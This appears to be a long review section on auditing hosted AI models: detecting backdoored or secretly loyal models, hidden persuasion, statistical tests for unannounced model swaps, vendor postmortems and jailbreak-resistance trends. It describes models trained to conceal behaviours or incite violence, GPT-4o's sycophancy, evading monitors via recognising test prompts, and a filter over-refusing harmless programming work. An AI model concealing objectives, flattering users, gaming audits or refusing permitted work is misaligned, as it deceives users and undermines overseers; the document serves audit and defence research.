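*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an automated investigator could find hidden behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was trained not to disclose it. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each version 16 times and could make ten guesses each time. With an ordinary chat interface, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Success depended heavily on the behaviour. The investigator found a hidden concern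 for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64.

The best extra tool, which had the model continue many pieces of plain text outside the chat format, raised the overall rate to 58.0%. Hosted services often don't allow this. Tools for reading the model's internal activity helped less, which is surprising given the audit by Marks and colleagues. None of the extra tools helped much with the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then gone through the stronger training against confessing.

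The experiment by Lamerton and Roger most closely matches the fear that a new owner might make a model serve the owner's interests. They trained three Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion weights, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. It did so in about 70% of conversations that met this condition and at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not.

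The researchers then tried five ways of exposing the loyalty through conversation, such as asking about it directly or writing the beginning of the model's reply for it. All five failed every time when the auditor didn't know who the beneficiary was, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the highest success rate on any model was 17%. Each rate comes from only 30 replies, so small differences between them mean little.

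Auditors who know about a change of control know whose interests to ask about, but on these figures they would still miss the loyalty most of the time. Examining the training data worked much better. A language model that read samples of it could pick out the planted examples, although it became less accurate as the researchers diluted them. But customers rarely see a vendor's training data, and a dishonest owner would have a strong incentive to leave the planted examples out of anything it showed them.

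### Slanted assistants and their users

A slant matters only if it changes what people think or do. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with a hidden instruction that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, they discussed obscure political topics, such as the Lacey Act of 1900. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare.

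Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who consulted the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more. On topics that conservatives tend to support, Democrats with the conservative version also had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift in opinion, compared with Democrats who had the neutral one. Participants who recognised the bias were no less affected by it, but this is only a correlation because the researchers could not assign recognition at random.

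Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slanted assistant under more natural conditions. They built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and let people use it for four weeks. Then they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups kept the unmodified assistant, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

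Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them roughly ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations. The open conversation shifted support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while the hidden persuasion shifted it by one point, which could easily have been chance.

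The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about economics. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect, however. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who saw the argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives just under 0.07 for the people who saw it, still far below 0.36. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

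Some users sensed that something was wrong. On five-point scales, people with the slanted assistant rated it about 0.13 points higher than the control group rated theirs for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, so an owner who watched only usage figures would have seen no drop during the eight weeks.

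Telling people about a bias may protect them better than leaving them to notice it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT, which tried to correct their misconceptions about economics. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. One version also showed OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. The warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive, but because it was arguing for the consensus among economists, they also helped people keep their misconceptions.

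The small effect that Velez and colleagues found is reassuring about politics, but less so about commercial advice. People seldom ask an assistant about basic income, whereas a pharmacist who uses the hospital's assistant asks about drugs all day. In an earlier part of the same study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to praise it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.101 three weeks later. The budget task by Fisher and colleagues is even closer to a purchasing decision, since 48% of participants asked the assistant for its opinion on how to divide the money.

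Velez and colleagues also changed only the system prompt and deliberately kept the persuasion gentle. A company that trained its model to persuade might have a larger effect, though users would be more likely to notice.

### Capability and conduct

In all these experiments, researchers made the change themselves and published what they had done. Matsuoka's review grades evidence with this in mind. A laboratory result on a poisoned model shows that an attack can work, but not that any vendor has poisoned its own model. The review covers public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and describes no case in which a dormant rule caused destruction across many deployed agents. The roughly 100 harmful models that JFrog, a security company, reported on Hugging Face contained ordinary malicious code rather than learned behaviour.

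The lack of known cases of secret training is only weak reassurance, because auditors with chat access often failed to find what researchers had planted. But secret training would be an awkward choice for most owners of hosted models, who can rewrite a system prompt in minutes or openly change their data terms. None of the experiments measured how often an owner would try it.

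## Detecting unannounced changes from outside

Customers who can only chat with a model have little chance of finding a secret objective in it. They can more easily check whether it is still the model they tested. They can do this without guessing what a new owner might have planted, as long as they have a record of the model's output from the time of approval and a way to compare it with current output.

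Comparing two answers to the same question is not enough to show whether a model has changed, because models generate text partly at random. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Even at temperature zero, when the model should always pick the most likely token, identical requests can get different replies, because a server processes many customers' requests together and which ones are grouped together slightly affects the calculations.

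The customer therefore has to compare patterns across many replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a hypothesis test. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that each possible reply has the same probability under both services. The tester collects replies from each service and rejects the assumption if the two sets differ by more than chance would plausibly explain.

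Such a test can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed or miss a real change. A test's power is the share of real changes it catches. A stricter threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed changes. Collecting more replies reduces both errors, but every request costs money, which adds up if the test runs every hour.

Running many tests together also produces more false alarms. A tester who checked 20 independent features of a text, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would get at least one false alarm 64% of the time. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025), which compares texts by features such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary, uses the standard remedy of dividing the 5% by the number of tests.

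### From benchmark scores to a single token

The most familiar method is to give the model a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and see whether its score changes. But a model's replies can change greatly without affecting its score. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between differences in score on a programming benchmark and differences in the text the models produced, partly because models can fail the same task in different ways. Benchmarks are also expensive to repeat. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, cost $5 a day and ended after 40 days.

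Gao and colleagues compare the text itself. In their main trials, they had each model continue the openings of 25 Wikipedia articles, about ten times each, for up to 50 tokens. They counted how often two continuations of the same opening had the same token in the same position. If two models are identical, one model's continuations should match the other's about as often as they match each other. To find out whether a gap could be due to chance, a tester can shuffle the continuations between the two models many times and see how often a random split produces a gap as large.

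With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical signature) 77.4% of the time in the median case. It also detected a short round of fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and tested on Wikipedia. Checking a commercial service cost less than a dollar.

Smaller changes are harder to detect this way. Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models, some of them fine-tuned on a single example. They scored each detection method by its AUC, the chance that it rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The text comparison scored 0.670. A benchmark of 100 algebra questions did better, at 0.878, because the researchers compared results question by question instead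 of comparing only the totals.

Their own method uses a single letter as its prompt and a single token of the reply. Some services will return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the reply. The tester sends the letter "x" repeatedly, records the logarithms of these probabilities, and averages them for each token before and after the suspected change:

difference = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

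The tester then shuffles the samples, as in the text comparison, to see whether the difference could be chance. The letter "x" can reveal unrelated changes because fine-tuning and compression usually alter weights throughout a model, which slightly shifts the probabilities for almost any input. The method scored 0.915 and could reliably detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the text comparison needed half of the weights to be removed. All the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

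The main drawback is that most services don't return probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, and only 23% returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, although its own service still accepted them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without token probabilities. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, and a small change in the weights doesn't affect the result if that token is much more likely than the others. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. The researchers find prompts that produce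 such ties, which they call border inputs, by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer.

After that, the tester sends each of five border inputs three times and compares the answers with a stored set of 50 per input. A single input is weak evidence, because an unchanged model choosing evenly between two tokens would give three matching answers a quarter of the time. It would do so on all five inputs only about once in a thousand tests. The researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched, depending on how thorough the search was.

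| Method | What the service must return | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (100 algebra questions) | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of generated text | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Single-token probabilities | Text and probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Text at temperature zero | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The border-input result comes from a later trial with nine models and a somewhat different set of changes, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. The text comparison also improved in that trial, reaching 0.88 at $67 a year when run at temperature zero.

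### Monitoring 189 endpoints

The single-token test costs 14 cents a year, which is cheap enough to run on many services at once. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from 10 providers. They did this for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses.

For each endpoint, they compared every 24 consecutive responses with the next 24. They reported a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations (a measure of usual variation) above the endpoint's recent average. They chose this strict rule because they couldn't check which changes were real. It should exclude nearly all random fluctuations, but it probably also missed small or gradual changes.

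They detected 37 changes, on 29 endpoints from seven providers. The table gives the total time they watched each provider's endpoints, added together.

| Provider | Changes | Changes per year | Endpoints | Years of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
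| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0.0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

At the average rate, a customer using one endpoint would see a detectable change about every 14 months. The averages for individual providers are less reliable, since several are based on only one or two changes.

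Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because the developer has published a fixed file. That share is high partly because providers that mainly offer open-weight models accounted for about three-quarters of the tracking time. But their endpoints also changed more often, about 1.1 times a year, compared with 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Azure together.

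The researchers wrote to some of the providers in June and July 2025 to ask about changes detected by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details and neither confirmed nor denied a particular change, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

A smaller study found a higher rate. The researchers who developed the border-input test ran it once a day on 53 inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, though 23 days is a short time and cheap endpoints may be less stable than others. One of the eight had a public explanation in Together AI's changelog, which recorded that on 29 January 2026 the company began sending requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model twice the size. The old name still worked, so users who didn't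 read the changelog could have missed the change.

### How often to test

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example runs a perfect test every 90 days. A change is equally likely to happen at any point between two tests, so it will go unnoticed for 45 days on average and almost 90 at worst. If the vendor reverses the change after 30 days, the hospital has only a one-in-three chance of testing during that time. In a real case from 2025, bugs in Anthropic's systems made Claude's replies worse for weeks before anyone identified them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

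Testing every hour solves that problem but causes more false alarms. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% will raise about nine false alarms a year. At the average rate in the 189-endpoint study, the hospital would have only 0.86 real changes a year, so about nine in ten alarms would be false even if the test caught every change. An organisation that monitored 20 endpoints would get a false alarm roughly every two days, and its staff would probably soon stop looking into them.

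One solution is to repeat the test with fresh samples after every alarm. If the two tests were independent, both would raise a false alarm about once in a million hours, or once in 114 years. They aren't fully independent, because a busy server can disturb several tests in a row. Waiting a few days before the second test reduces this problem but delays the response.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) limits the total risk of a false alarm over any number of tests by treating them as a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each new prompt is scored, bets that the original and current models' scores will differ in the way they have so far. A program then scores both models' replies for a behaviour such as toxicity. If the models behave the same, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching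 100 units is at most 1%. Raising the alarm at 100 units therefore keeps the false alarm risk within 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The tester can also allow for small changes, so that only larger ones raise an alarm.

### Services that supply a different model

Comparing a service with its own past can't reveal a substitution that began before the first measurement. To detect such a substitution, a tester needs a trusted reference, such as the developer's own service or a downloaded copy of the weights.

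Gao and colleagues used Meta's published weights to check 31 endpoints that offered its Llama models in the summer of 2024. The replies from 11 did not match the weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together AI.

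Researchers have found much larger discrepancies among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. They found 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models on each of three popular services with a fingerprinting program, which identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. In 11 of the 24 cases, the replies looked like those of a model other than the one advertised. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

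In a trial with models of known identity, the program wrongly flagged 3% of honest services. At that rate, the expected number of false alarms among the 11 mismatches is less than one. A service could also pass the identity check and still perform poorly. The program recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, but the model's accuracy on a medical exam was about 37% there, compared with 84% on Google's own service. The researchers could not determine why.

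Gateways, which offer many vendors' models through one address, also vary widely. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten unnamed gateways. Its classifier recognised 97% of replies from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5. On the nine gateways that offered the model, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. One gateway also charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied, although eight of the ten charged the right amount. Audits of resellers and gateways provide little evidence about the large vendors, but they show that a company between developer and user can affect the service the user receives more than anything the developer does.

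A provider could also make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) look for the few odd replies this would produce. They run a copy of the advertised model and calculate how improbable each reply is under it. Honest providers differ in temperature and other settings, which makes all their replies somewhat more or less probable. The test corrects for this shift and then counts the replies that are still extremely improbable.

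With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test caught a provider that swapped one request in ten at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 ordinary commercial endpoints that the researchers treated as honest. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test caught none of these partial swaps under the same false-alarm rules. However, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, the new test caught at most 7% of cases with long replies, even when a quarter of the requests went to the old release. The new test also requires the advertised model's weights, so customers cannot use it to check GPT or Claude.

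*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) instead asks models for random numbers, because models differ in which numbers they tend to produce. The test can also estimate the share of requests a provider is diverting to a cheaper model. Suppose the advertised model gives an unusual answer 2% of the time, the cheaper model 52% of the time, and the service being tested 17% of the time. The diverted share is then (17 − 2) / (52 − 2), or 30%. For pairs of models different enough to tell apart, the test caught a 30% diversion 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases.

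However, the same test flagged 14 of 15 pairs of live providers offering the same model. The researchers attribute the differences to compression and to the software that runs the models, so a flag doesn't prove that a provider has substituted another model. Some honest practices also cause false accusations. Mei and colleagues' test flagged one provider in 79% to 99% of audits, depending on the type of request, even though the provider's documentation discloses that it adds its own system prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by comparing the software tools that models use rather than the text they write. It told the models apart in all 630 pairs that its developers tested.

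### What an alarm leaves open

A customer can learn from an alarm that a model's output has changed, but not who changed it or why. xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts on three occasions in 2025. The company blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a faulty update, and a statistical test could not have distinguished between these causes. The timing of a change is also weak evidence of its cause. At the average rate in the 189-endpoint study, about one endpoint in five would change in any three-month period, so a change soon after the sale of a vendor could easily be a coincidence.

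The size of an alarm also doesn't show whether the change did any harm. One of the changes at Chutes, a hosting company, replaced the tokens in the replies but left their probabilities the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change in how the system converts numbers into text. They suggest using their test as a cheap first check to decide when to investigate further. To investigate, the hospital would repeat its own test with the 400 discharge letters, since that test measures what its pharmacists care about.

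Some harmful changes would not set off an alarm. Hourly monitoring would probably have detected the changes in August, when the hospital's vendor compressed its model and rewrote the system prompt. But the safety filter it tightened in March affected only certain questions about medicines, so the reply to "x" would have stayed the same. A dishonest provider could also learn to recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that being caught cheating this way would damage a provider's reputation more than being caught making an undisclosed update.

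Customers may also need permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers had terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that could cover it. Developers sometimes enforce such terms. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models under a clause about competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Developers are unlikely to act against a hospital that checks its own assistant, but independent researchers who run large monitoring studies have more reason to worry.

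## What updates have done to accuracy and safety

Researchers have tested whether updates usually make a model better or worse by giving successive versions of the same model the same tasks. These updates involved no change of owner, so the results also provide a baseline for how often models get worse anyway. A customer who suspects a new owner of making a model worse needs that baseline for comparison.

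### ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a study from Stanford and Berkeley, made the subject widely known. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
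| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct |
| Opinion survey | 97.6% answered | 22.1% answered |
| Sensitive questions | 21% answered | 5% answered |
| Sensitive questions with a trick to bypass safeguards | 78% answered | 31% answered |

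GPT-3.5 often moved in the opposite direction. Its score on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, and it answered slightly more of the sensitive questions.

Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that its behaviour had changed but that nothing in the study showed a loss of ability. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The first version of the study had tested only primes, so this change looked like a collapse in ability.

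Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and the March version still scored 84.0%. The two results probably differ because the teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of those are even, and the March version could recognise even numbers as composite. GPT-4's response to the request to reason step by step clearly changed. In March it wrote out its steps, in replies averaging 638 characters, but in June it ignored the request and gave only an answer of about four characters.

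The fall in working code was also largely due to format. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. Without the marks, the June code was better than the March code. Format could also produce a false gain. On the Wikipedia questions, the March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the surrounding software couldn't read.

James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. For a company whose product was built on GPT-4, however, the lost format mattered as much as a lost ability would have, because a program that ran the June code without cleaning it would have failed nine times in ten. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point. Unlike a lost ability, though, a format problem is easy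 to fix once someone has found it.

### Better on average, worse on some cases

Software engineers call it a regression when a new version fails at something the old version did correctly. A model can regress on many cases while its average score rises.

Suppose a company uses a model to pick out urgent complaints and tests it on 1,000 old ones. The old version judges 860 correctly. The new version corrects 95 of the 140 mistakes but gets 18 complaints wrong that the old version got right:

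860 + 95 − 18 = 937

Accuracy rises from 86.0% to 93.7%, which the vendor can fairly call an improvement. But these totals don't show how many of the new version's 63 mistakes are on cases the old version got right. It could be anywhere from none to all of them.

It also matters which cases the update broke. Suppose 40 of the complaints concern faulty medical devices. The old version judged 36 of these correctly, and all 18 new failures are among those 36. If the new version still gets the other four wrong, accuracy on medical devices has fallen from 90% to 45%, even though the overall score has risen by almost eight points.

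The overall figures resemble a real result from *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024), an early statement of the problem. The researchers asked five GPT-3.5 models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, to label online comments as toxic or harmless. They used two sets of comments and four versions of the prompt, and compared each model with every later one. In one comparison, accuracy on 1,000 comments rose from 86.1% to 93.8%, but 1.8% of the previously correct answers became wrong.

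Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons. In 87.9% of the comparisons where it rose, at least one previously correct answer still became wrong. In a set of discussions from the programming site GitHub, 90% of the answers that went from right to wrong were on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the set. Retesting only the borderline cases would have missed most of the failures, since 63.8% of them involved comments on which the model gave the same answer 20 times out of 20.

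More than half of the updates helped some prompts and hurt others. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend recording prompts as well as model versions, and setting a minimum score for each important group of cases. Testing every case separately would raise too many alarms because individual answers change often. Their figures probably overstate what a customer would see in a single update, since some of the comparisons skip several versions.

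GPT-4's medical exam results show similar turnover. The score fell by 4.2 points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of the answers changed, so at most 8.2% went from right to wrong and at most 4.0% from wrong to right. Chance would have produced some of these changes. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey, between 2.8% and 7.0% of its answers differed, compared with 27% between the March and June versions.

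### Vendors' accounts of their own failures

Outside researchers can measure a change, but usually only the vendor can explain it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to an updated version of GPT-4o, a model it has since retired. The update flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to the combined effect of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model in training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

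The rollout finished on 25 April. Late on 27 April, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted about five days. OpenAI did not say what share of users it affected, but a completed rollout would have reached everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company's first post on the incident, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

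OpenAI tested the update before release, but no test specifically measured flattery. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which had helped cause the problem, so the trial was unlikely to expose it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It has since promised to test for flattery, let behaviour problems block a release, and announce even subtle updates, which it had not done in this case.

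Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline in Claude's replies in August and September 2025 to three bugs in the systems that run the models, not to training. On 5 August, one bug began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic made the problem worse. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

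The other two bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other sometimes made a model drop the most likely next token. Anthropic finished the last repair on its own service by 16 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared. The routing error affected a much smaller share of requests on other hosts, at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

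Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made users' complaints look contradictory. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service. It also wrote that it never lowers quality to cope with demand, but customers cannot verify this.

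Users of Claude Code had similar trouble in 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company made three changes in March and April that lowered the product's quality, and it had reversed or fixed all of them by 20 April. It reduced the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. It introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. It also added a system prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions. The instruction had passed several weeks of tests, but it lowered scores by 3% on one test in a broader set run later.

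Anthropic's account does not include the share of users affected. Developers who sent requests directly to the same models saw no decline, because the faults were in the product built around the models. For the same reason, a fixed model version would not have protected Claude Code's users. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the deletion bug from Anthropic's staff, and the company now wants more staff to use the same version as the public. It also tests every change to the system prompt on each model separately.

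In all three episodes, users' reactions exposed problems that the vendor's tests had missed. Vendors choose which failures to explain in this much detail, so their accounts are poor evidence of how often such failures happen. They sometimes admit smaller failures in passing. In early 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman conceded that the company had "screwed up" a new ChatGPT version's writing, as Wilkins reported in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*.

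### Resistance to misuse

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and people try to get around the refusals with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests.

Newer models are generally harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one as in the other. The time needed rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Biological misuse is one of the areas that developers defend most heavily, and the institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

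*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 GPT and Llama models and found that the methods generally succeeded less often on newer models, especially within the same family. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found that models from four vendors had improved on the previous generation but still differed in resistance. The vendors' ranking stayed the same, with Anthropic's model the most resistant.

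An update can also strengthen one defence without improving others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests about biological, chemical, nuclear and explosive weapons and about cyberattacks. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. Ten expert-designed jailbreaks were universal for biology on xAI's Grok 4.3, and none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other areas, Grok 4.5 was as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. The tests found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

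A single harmful request can still succeed against a model with no known universal jailbreak. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used an automated attacker to make 7,826 harmful requests in two ways. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful. The attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.72% on Fable 5, but 8.19% on the newer Fable 5.1. Some of the rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may be due to the attacker, which was a newer model in the Fable 5.1 tests.

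Fable 5 also did well partly because it often gave no reply. Under the stronger of the two kinds of attack, it replied to 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. When the models replied, the attacks succeeded at much closer rates, 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Declining more requests makes a model safer against misuse, but it can hinder honest users, as programmers found when Fable 5's new filter flagged harmless work.

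OpenAI's GPT-5 appears to have become safer for people in distress within two months of its release, without a change of name. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Futurism reported that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of them and the older GPT-4o to 52. The difference could be chance, but it is no sign of improvement. OpenAI replied that the test did not cover an update from early October 2025.

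OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that this update, made with advice from more than 170 mental-health experts, cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. In one set of mental-health conversations, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 27% to 92%, according to heise's *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions*. In 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, it rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI ran these tests itself and decided what counted as satisfactory. Even so, a clinic that had rejected GPT-5 in August based on its own tests would have needed to retest it in October.

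### Security of generated code

Programmers now use models to write much of their code, and code can work perfectly while leaving an opening for attackers. de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, measured how often this happens in successive versions of models from seven developers. They gave 32 models 119 programming tasks, 100 times each, and ran every program against one set of tests for function and another for security. Their main measure is the share of programs that work but are insecure:

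gap = share that work − share that work and are secure

The table shows how the gap changed for each developer's flagship models, in percentage points. A negative number means that the gap narrowed.

| Developer | Versions compared | Middle against first | Newest against first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol | −20.5 | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V3.2, V4 Pro | −1.1* | −9.4 |
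| MiniMax | M2.1, M2.5, M3 | +1.0* | −5.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3, Qwen 3 Coder, Qwen 3.5 | +0.5* | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 4.7, GLM 5.2 | −1.4* | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, K2.5, K2.7 Code | +0.5* | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | −6.5 | −2.7* |

\* Small enough to be chance.

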